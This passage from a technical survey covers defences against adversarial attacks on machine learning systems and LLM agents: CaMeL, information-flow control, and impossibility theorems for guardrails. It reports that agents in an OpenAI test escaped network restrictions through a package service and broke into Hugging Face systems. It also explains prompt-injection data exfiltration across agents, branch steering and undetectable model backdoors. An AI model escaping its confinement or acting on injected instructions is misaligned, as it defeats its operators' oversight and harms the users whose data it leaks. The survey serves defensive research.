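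This is acceptable for spam, because one missed message does little harm and the provider cares about the total. Where one failure could be disastrous, the defender can give it a very low utility, so that even a small probability of it affects the decision. That works only if the defender has given the failure some probability. An attack that nobody thought of gets none, and the method has no equivalent of a certificate to cover it.

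These methods are most convincing where the attacker is running a business for profit and the defender sees many attacks, as in spam and payment fraud. The defender can then estimate profits and costs from experience and notice quickly when a forecast is wrong. It is much harder to justify a probability distribution over the aims of an attacker who may strike only once.

### Whether secrecy helps the defender

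If a defender gains from knowing the attacker's aims and beliefs, an attacker should gain from knowing the defender's choices. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures this gain for attackers who can't see or query the defender's image classifier, so they build their adversarial examples on a substitute model of their own. The defender and the attacker each choose between an ordinary model and one with a defence such as adversarial training. Across 9 attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their substitute was the same kind as the defender's model.

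For one attack on ImageNet, the defender's average error rates were:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If a defender announces that it will use a defended model, the attacker can use the matching substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by keeping the choice secret and picking the ordinary model at random 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses.

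Secrecy therefore helps the defender by 0.34 percentage points in this case. Fenaux and colleagues made the same comparison for each of the nine attacks on two image collections. Openness left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10. They conclude correctly that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict they measured is very small.

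Even this small disadvantage comes from how they define openness. Their open defender must choose one model and announce it. A defender could instead follow Kerckhoffs' principle by announcing the policy of using the ordinary model 21.53% of the time and keeping only each random draw secret. The attacker would learn nothing useful, because both substitutes produce the same 36.07% error rate.

Keeping a model's parameters secret is also no substitute for a defence. On CIFAR-10, one of the nine attacks raised the average error rate of ordinary models to 98.43% without access to their parameters. None of the nine raised the average for defended models above 30%.

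## The case for securing the system around the model

The approaches described so far mostly try to make the model harder to fool. Many security engineers would rather assume that attackers can fool it, and limit what a fooled model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this to how an operating system treats the programs it runs. A program can request access to a file, but the operating system controls whether the request is granted. Likewise, a language model could request to send an email, and ordinary software with fixed rules would control whether the email goes out.

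Securing the system around the model suits agents well, because an agent does most of its harm through actions that software can check. This approach has developed mainly as a response to prompt injection.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Web developers have dealt with a similar attack since the 1990s. Many websites look up information in a database with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site builds its command by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks:

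```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` ends the quoted text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition holds for every row, and the visitor receives every customer's record.

Developers can stop this attack with a parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it can only treat the text as a name to look up.

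Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C (2025) concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but both defences rely on the model's learned tendency to comply. Nasr and colleagues got past such defences with adaptive attacks.

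David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker with no privileges can get the model to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers should therefore consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the design needs safeguards that don't depend on the model.

### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text, which is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools.

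CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds a complete system on this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses their main example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

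1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
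3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a title and an address. It can do nothing else.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Values inherit the labels of whatever they came from, so the title and the address carry the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and its labels. The policy for `send_email` might allow the email only if the recipient may already read the attachment, and otherwise ask the user.

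Now suppose an attacker, Eve, has edited the notes.

| Eve's change to the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to forward every file to her | Nothing happens, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no line that forwards files |
| Replaces Bob's address with her own | The policy stops the email, because Eve may not read the document |
| Names a different document, which Bob may not read | The policy stops the email |
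| Names a different document, which Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document |

The second row shows the flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in Willison's original design. Separating the two models keeps the steps intact, but Eve can still corrupt the values that pass through them, so CaMeL also needs the labels. However, people often send a document because the recipient doesn't have access to it yet, and the policy makes the interpreter interrupt those legitimate requests too.

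### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the first part of the guarantee control-flow integrity. Let $u$ be the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Let $P(u)$ be the program that the privileged model writes, and let $d$ be all the untrusted data that the agent reads. Then

$$\mathrm{calls}(u,d) \in \mathrm{Paths}(P(u)) \quad \text{for every } d,$$

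which means that the agent's tool calls always follow a path that the program already contained. If the program has two branches, untrusted data may decide which one the agent takes, but it can't add a third. The second part of the guarantee is that every tool call satisfies the policy.

Like a certificate, this argument covers the worst case. Its advantage over certificates for images is that nobody has to choose an $\varepsilon$, because the untrusted data can be any text. It also assumes nothing about the quarantined model, so it holds even if the attacker dictates every word that model returns. It does assume that the interpreter works, that the labels and policies are right, and that the request itself is safe. The last assumption fails if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the privileged model then sees that text.

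CaMeL doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. If a user asks whether the landlord has agreed to a lower rent, hidden text in an email can make the quarantined model answer yes without any tool call breaking a rule. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that a permitted action is wise, as when Bob gets the wrong document. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can rewrite the whole message, though not change who receives it.

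### Tasks solved, time and tokens

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts, plus planted attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Others have measured much lower scores. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw.

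The score depends heavily on the set-up. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved its success on the banking tasks. The privileged model also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

CaMeL seems to reduce the performance of stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents and found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They used no policies, so the full defence would probably lower it further.

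CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. *CapLite* (2026) reports 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, and *ToolFence* (2026) reports 81.7 seconds compared with 6.3. Both papers propose more efficient alternatives. Some of the extra time and token use is avoidable, since a program that breaks a policy on its last line has already run every line before it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs and sends it back to the privileged model for repair if some path through it would break a rule.

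Even the newest models may still need a secured system around them. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5, but the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. They point out that adaptive attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. Willison objects to relying on the model because "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

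### Information-flow tracking and simpler designs

An agent can use labels without fixing its whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, in which the model chooses one action at a time while software keeps track of what it has read. If a result depends on two values $a$ and $b$, its permitted readers are

$$R(a) \cap R(b),$$

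and it counts as untrusted if either value does.

The same rule can prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures that only she and Alex may read. Another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply to Marco may be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply without asking.

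With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Microsoft has since added experimental versions of it to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and, working with GitHub, to the coding assistant Copilot CLI. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public, and that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted. An agent that reads a lot of email may then ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests.

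Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving up on general-purpose agents for now. They describe six designs, including the one behind CaMeL, that follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In the simplest design, a customer service agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this rule with the proof checker Isabelle. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if its attacker can't learn anything that an attacker of the reference agent couldn't. The proof shows that any plan is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool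 an injection could use. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

Withdrawing the tools also prevents an agent from replying to an email after reading it. Dongol notes that software that refuses every tool call is perfectly secure by this definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

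Asking the user for approval keeps the tools available, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use that approval to send a message containing private data before the agent sends the intended reply. Having the user approve the exact text of the message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the agent's messages may still learn a little.

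### Gaps in the protection

Peters-Gill and colleagues defeated a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. A database agent retrieved job applications, a coordinator summarized them, and a messaging agent was supposed to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated such requests as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

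The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channels.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program starts with two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both true. If a secret bank balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. It then sends an email if `rich` is true, so the email goes out exactly when the balance is high. But when the balance is high, no line changes `rich`, so the interpreter never labels it secret and the policy allows the email.

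Attackers would struggle to exploit this directly because they don't write the program, but it is still a failure of the component that everyone has to trust. Garby and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved in Lean that its labels don't miss such flows. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

Capable agents may also attack the software that confines them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an OpenAI test of agents with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete checking, since the package service could make requests that the agents could not. That diagnosis is convincing, but it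 also means the guarantee fails if engineers overlook a single route.

### Tasks whose steps come from untrusted text

Some useful tasks can't have a plan fixed in advance. An agent asked to do everything due today on a to-do list has to get the steps from the list, and one learning to use an unfamiliar service may have to get them from a web page. Strict separation rules out such tasks, or at least makes them much harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to programs whose steps were fixed before the data was seen. AgentDojo may even understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which every task requires the agent to change its plans along the way and follow a helpful instruction it comes across.

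One reply is that a planner can often predict what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. To cover possibilities such as a cookie banner blocking the page, the planner writes a program with about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for an AgentDojo task. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That is impressive for a planner that never sees the screen, but a defender still loses at least 43%. The design also allows a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can get the agent to click on it, because closing banners is part of the program.

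Another reply is to let the planner see a small, restricted part of the untrusted data. FIDES can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, although the attacker may still be able to control which answer the model gives.

Neither reply helps with the to-do list, where the agent's whole task is to follow the text. Whoever can write to the list must have some power over the agent. The defender can decide how much, for example by letting entries create calendar events but not payments, and software can enforce that decision. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

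### Classifiers whose output is the decision

A spam filter can do harm without access to any tools, because the spammer only wants it to answer "legitimate", and a useful filter must be able to give that answer. David C describes a similar case where a language model scores job applications and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. CaMeL could prevent that CV from making the system email out other candidates' details, but a high score is a permitted output. Microsoft accordingly tells developers they don't need FIDES if the worst case is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action.

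Isolation can at least keep one bad input from affecting the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects and sends invoices, using a separate model to read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into marking it as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant send anything else.

The defender can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. Suppose a bank lets a fraud classifier approve up to 500 dollars per account per day and has a person check anything above that. Even an attacker who fools the classifier every time can take at most 500 dollars per account per day, though an attacker with 200 stolen accounts can still take 100,000 dollars a day. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may have no similar limit unless it has another source of information, such as a map.

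The same difficulty remains inside CaMeL. When the quarantined model extracts Bob's address or checks whether a cookie banner is on the screen, its output determines what the program does next, so fooling it is an ordinary evasion attack. Policies can catch some of the results, such as an email to Eve. They help much less with a click, which may close a banner or open a malicious site depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against branch steering in such agents to be probabilistic.

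## The case that no general guarantee is possible

Two different claims support the view that machine learning will never have a general guarantee of robustness. The first is that such a guarantee is mathematically impossible, however good the engineering. The second is that researchers haven't defined the problem precisely enough for anyone to solve it. If the first claim is true, no later work can change it, but a better definition may be enough to resolve the second.

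### Problems that nobody has defined

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image models. The team includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences described earlier. Work on those defences at least had an agreed limit on the attacker and an agreed measure of success.

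A jailbreak is supposed to make a model produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a near-perfect score while missing the harmful outputs that the judge also misses. The set of allowed attacks is just as vague. Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the image can change, because an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has achieved nothing when the model answers "dog". Developers never want a language model to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so prompts have no natural limit. Yet some successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied.

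Privacy has become harder to define too. Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data, but a model may be able to summarise the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having been trained on the book. Machine unlearning used to mean removing the influence of one record, which has exact solutions. Now developers want to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons, while keeping related biology.

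If nobody can define success, attackers have no clear quantity to maximize, and defenders can't train against the worst case or prove anything about it. Rando and colleagues add that people still find worse failures by hand than automated searches do, and that companies update their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier tests.

Some of these obstacles are shrinking. The team considers poisoning experiments on leading models too expensive, but Souly and colleagues ran them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. AI agents have also begun to write attack algorithms that beat the earlier automated ones. The argument also fits some problems much better than others. The team acknowledges that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email. CaMeL's guarantee about tool calls covers any text an attacker might write, so an unlimited attacker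 doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee. The lack of a definition of forbidden behaviour is a more serious obstacle, especially for jailbreaks.

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that the problems may look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. The researchers reply that a model can express the same knowledge in so many ways that "never" is hard to define or test. A third view is that companies may be able to make failures rare enough by combining safeguards and keeping the details secret. The researchers agree that this has protected users, but object that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously.

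The last opposing view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think that this may be true for average attacks, but that most models still produce harmful text under the worst ones. This claim is more modest than their title and more convincing. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrow, formal problems, as the field once did with small changes to images.

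An impossibility proof also needs definitions. To prove that a filter must miss some forbidden text, a researcher has to specify which texts are forbidden. The mathematical results therefore all start from a precisely defined problem, and their importance depends on whether defenders face that problem.

### Inputs with thousands of dimensions

In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose every input is a point in a cube with $d$ dimensions, such as an image whose $d$ values run from 0 to 1. Pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except perhaps one. The other answers then fill at least half of the cube, and in high dimensions almost every point is close to a set that large. The share of the cube that lies more than $\varepsilon$ away from it is at most

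$$\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

whatever $d$ is. Now suppose that the inputs of the chosen class are nowhere more than $U$ times as dense as uniformly random points. Then at most $U$ times that share of them are both classified correctly and safe from every change of overall size $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 2$, the share is about one in 3.6 million. If $U$ is 1,000, at least 99.97% of the class's inputs are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within that distance. A change of size 2, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 9 units, which is close to the usual limit in tests.

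The result depends heavily on $U$. Suppose one class consists of dark images, with random pixel values between 0 and 0.5, and the other of bright images, with random values between 0.5 and 1. Each class fills only one part in $2^{3072}$ of the cube, so $U$ is about $10^{925}$ and the theorem rules out nothing of practical interest. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 is very robust on these images. A typical dark image averages 0.25, and raising that to 0.5 takes a change of size $0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} = 13.9$.

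Photographs are far from uniformly random, and nobody has a good estimate of $U$ for them. Like the accuracy trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues, the theorem shows that vulnerability is unavoidable for some data, but it can't show that this is true of real images.

### Learning when an attacker is present

Results from learning theory are more encouraging. For a fixed perturbation set, Hoeffding's inequality applies to robust accuracy just as it does to ordinary accuracy. If the defender chooses among $N$ classifiers using $m$ examples, the probability that any measured robust accuracy is off by more than $t$ is at most

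$$2N e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, every classifier's measured robust accuracy is within about 3 percentage points of its true value, at 95% confidence. A defender who picks the classifier with the highest measured accuracy therefore gets one within about 6 points of the best of the million.

Most useful families of classifiers are infinite, so theorists replace $N$ with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Daniel Cullina and colleagues extended the standard theory to evasion attacks in 2018. They found that the relevant dimension for linear classifiers stays the same when an attacker can shift an input within limits such as a maximum change per feature. For other families, an attacker can raise or lower the dimension.

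In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved more generally that any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, whatever the perturbation set. However, the learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the family, such as a majority vote among many members. Their bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the VC dimension, so it may be far too large to use.

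These theorems are general in that they cover every data distribution and every perturbation set that the defender specifies in advance. But they only guarantee a result close to the best that the family can achieve. If no classifier in the family is robust, as Shafahi and colleagues proved for some data, the one the learner finds won't be robust either. The learner also needs to find the worst input in each perturbation set, and projected gradient descent can't be trusted to find it.

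### The complexity of attack and defence

Attackers and defenders face searches of different kinds. An attacker needs one bad input, and anyone can check it by running the model. A defender needs parameters that withstand every allowed input, so checking a proposed defence is itself a hard search:

$$\text{attack: } \exists x' \in S(x)\;\; f_\theta(x') \ne f_\theta(x), \qquad \text{defence: } \exists \theta\;\; \forall x' \in S(x)\;\; f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x).$$

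The defender's model must also remain accurate, which the formula leaves out. Marro's University of Bologna thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, proves that the attacker's problem is NP-complete, while finding a locally robust model is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Complexity theorists generally expect $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones, and to remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly.

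Both results concern the hardest cases, so they may not explain the attackers' record. Worst-case hardness made little difference in Marro's own experiments. On about 2,200 images and six small networks, the thesis compared ordinary attacks with a slow method that finds the smallest successful change. The ordinary attacks needed changes only 2% to 5% larger on average. Attacks succeed even though the attacker's problem is NP-complete, so the hardness of the defender's problem doesn't rule out successful defences. Defenders can also choose models that are easy to check, as the builders of Lipschitz networks do.

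Marro describes a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the asymmetry between attack and defence. It runs its own attack on each incoming input to estimate how close the input is to one that would get a different answer, and flags inputs that are too close. With exact attacks, running this defence is NP-complete and fooling it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Exact attacks are too slow for large networks, so a practical version must use approximate ones.

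### Backdoors and filters that escape every efficient test

Cryptography provides stronger barriers, because cryptographers assume that certain problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an untrusted contractor hired to train a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model, as long as secure digital signatures exist. Only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that activate it. For one way of training a simple network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read all the parameters and training data. That result needs a stronger assumption, related to the problems behind lattice cryptography.

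A defender therefore can't rely on an efficient test to certify that any model from any supplier is free of backdoors. But the theorem assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't cover defenders who train the model themselves with their own random numbers. It may also be possible to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can find. Randomised smoothing's certificate holds for any underlying classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a trigger within the certified radius can't change the smoothed answer.

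*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses similar tools to study filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model. It proves that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter must let innocent prompts through, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that some cryptographic puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve.

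Ball and colleagues argue that a filter should use less compute than the model it protects, since otherwise the defender could use the filter as the model. They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which concerns specially constructed models whose behaviour they call contrived. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every model, but a company only needs one that works for its own.

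They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that an oracle decides what counts as harmful, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Some harms, such as a subtly discriminatory business plan, may be that hard to recognize, but a company that can describe what it forbids has an easier task.

### Vassilev's theorem

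The best-known and broadest impossibility claim comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block unacceptable prompts. A journal version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. In June, NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced that no finite set of guardrails can be universally robust against adversarial prompts.

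The proof in the preprint follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A policy blocks a set of prompts $\Gamma$, which Vassilev argues is infinite. A checker is a program that accepts a proof only if the proved statement is true. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a prompt and $n$ is a number.

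1. There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Now write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program mentions $n$ only once, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the rest takes 100,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program has about 100,020 bits, far fewer than $n$.
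4. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than $n$ bits, and the statement the checker had accepted would be false. So the program never outputs anything, and the checker has no proof of the statement for any blocked prompt.

The checker therefore can't prove some true statements, but those statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is forbidden. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Every prompt the proof discusses belongs to $\Gamma$, so by definition the policy already blocks it. The search program also has to go through the members of $\Gamma$, which assumes there is a procedure for listing them.

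The theorem applies even to policies that are easy to enforce. Suppose a company blocks every prompt that contains the word "casino". There are infinitely many such prompts, and nobody can prove how long their shortest programs are, but a few lines of code enforce the policy perfectly. The claim that every finite set of guardrails fails is also false as stated, because the single rule "refuse everything" blocks every adversarial prompt. That rule makes the system useless, so a meaningful limit must account for the legitimate requests that a filter blocks.

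Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The proof has two cases. In the first, each blocked prompt can be output by some program of up to $n$ bits, so the statement about length is false for all of them. The checker then has no proof of the statement, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied, although it requires a *true* statement without a proof. Once $n$ is slightly larger than the longest prompt, only this case can occur, because a program can store the prompt and print it. In the second case, the proof repeats the earlier argument and has the same gap.

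If text length is limited, a perfect filter always exists in principle. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out that the forbidden outputs up to any given length form a finite set, which a program could store and look up. Nobody could build that table in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ texts of a million tokens. Vassilev is right that no organization could test every prompt, but that is a limit on resources and has nothing to do with Gödel. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) likewise finds that the safety of a single finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an infeasible amount of computation, and that no single procedure covers all finite systems.

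No published rebuttal of Vassilev's proof seems to have appeared. Trade coverage such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim. Vassilev also argues informally that language is so ambiguous that attackers have practically unlimited ways to disguise a request. This is plausible, and the record of broken defences supports it, but it rests on experience rather than proof.

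### A limit that counts lost requests

Amer and colleagues prove a theorem much closer to the announced result. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

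The guard must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a defender could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible.

An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, but none can determine in every case whether a statement of arithmetic is false. Nor can any algorithm always determine whether a program would delete a file when run, because the program may first carry out a calculation that might never end. But software that monitors a program as it runs and blocks any attempt to delete a file can enforce a ban on deletion exactly, provided that it detects every action.

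A guard's mistakes can be infinite in number and still be very rare. Some finite list of texts covers all but a billionth of ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list blocks every forbidden text, and the permitted texts it wrongly blocks make up at most a billionth of ordinary use. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no general procedure can construct the guard from the list.

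If a guard sometimes passes forbidden texts, a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage from attackers. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success does a million dollars of damage. The expected loss is then at least 100 dollars per use, however well the guard handles all other uses. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a tolerated error rate for policies defined by meaning or effect, and specifying the kind of use and the adversary it applies to.

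### Rulebooks for agents that write programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether they may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For three natural rules, no pair of rulebooks can classify every program correctly:

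| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

The forbidden action is the easiest case to follow. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If the program performs the action, the gatekeeper will have evidence of a violation, but the gatekeeper can't prove by watching that it never will. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, and it follows that no rulebook can tell for every program whether it will perform the forbidden action.

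Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a proof that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and is safe. Here the statement without a proof is that the program is safe, which is what a gatekeeper needs to know. Vassilev's theorem doesn't connect its statement without a proof to what a gatekeeper needs to know.

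A time limit makes every rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit will be wrong about some program. In the worst case, then, a check that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions when the program attempts them.

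To see how often ordinary programs are unsafe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones. Of those whose behaviour could be determined, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of these. An 8-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe programs, depending on program length. These results are reassuring about accidents, but an attacker would write a program to behave safely until the test ended.

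But the gatekeeper can avoid classifying every program by using a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for extensions to the Linux kernel works roughly this way, rejecting any program it can't prove safe. This approach also rejects some harmless programs. In Pérez-Acle's small finite models, the simplest list for the forbidden action admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For secrets, the corresponding shares were 35.3% and 10.9%.

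### Monitoring and updating

The sound theorems rule out a perfect guard for undecidable policies, a rulebook that certifies every safe program, an efficient test that finds every backdoor, and a fast filter that works for every model. A defender can still prove guarantees for a stated perturbation set, a restricted class of programs, or actions that software can observe and stop. The theorems also set no minimum on how often a good filter fails in ordinary use.

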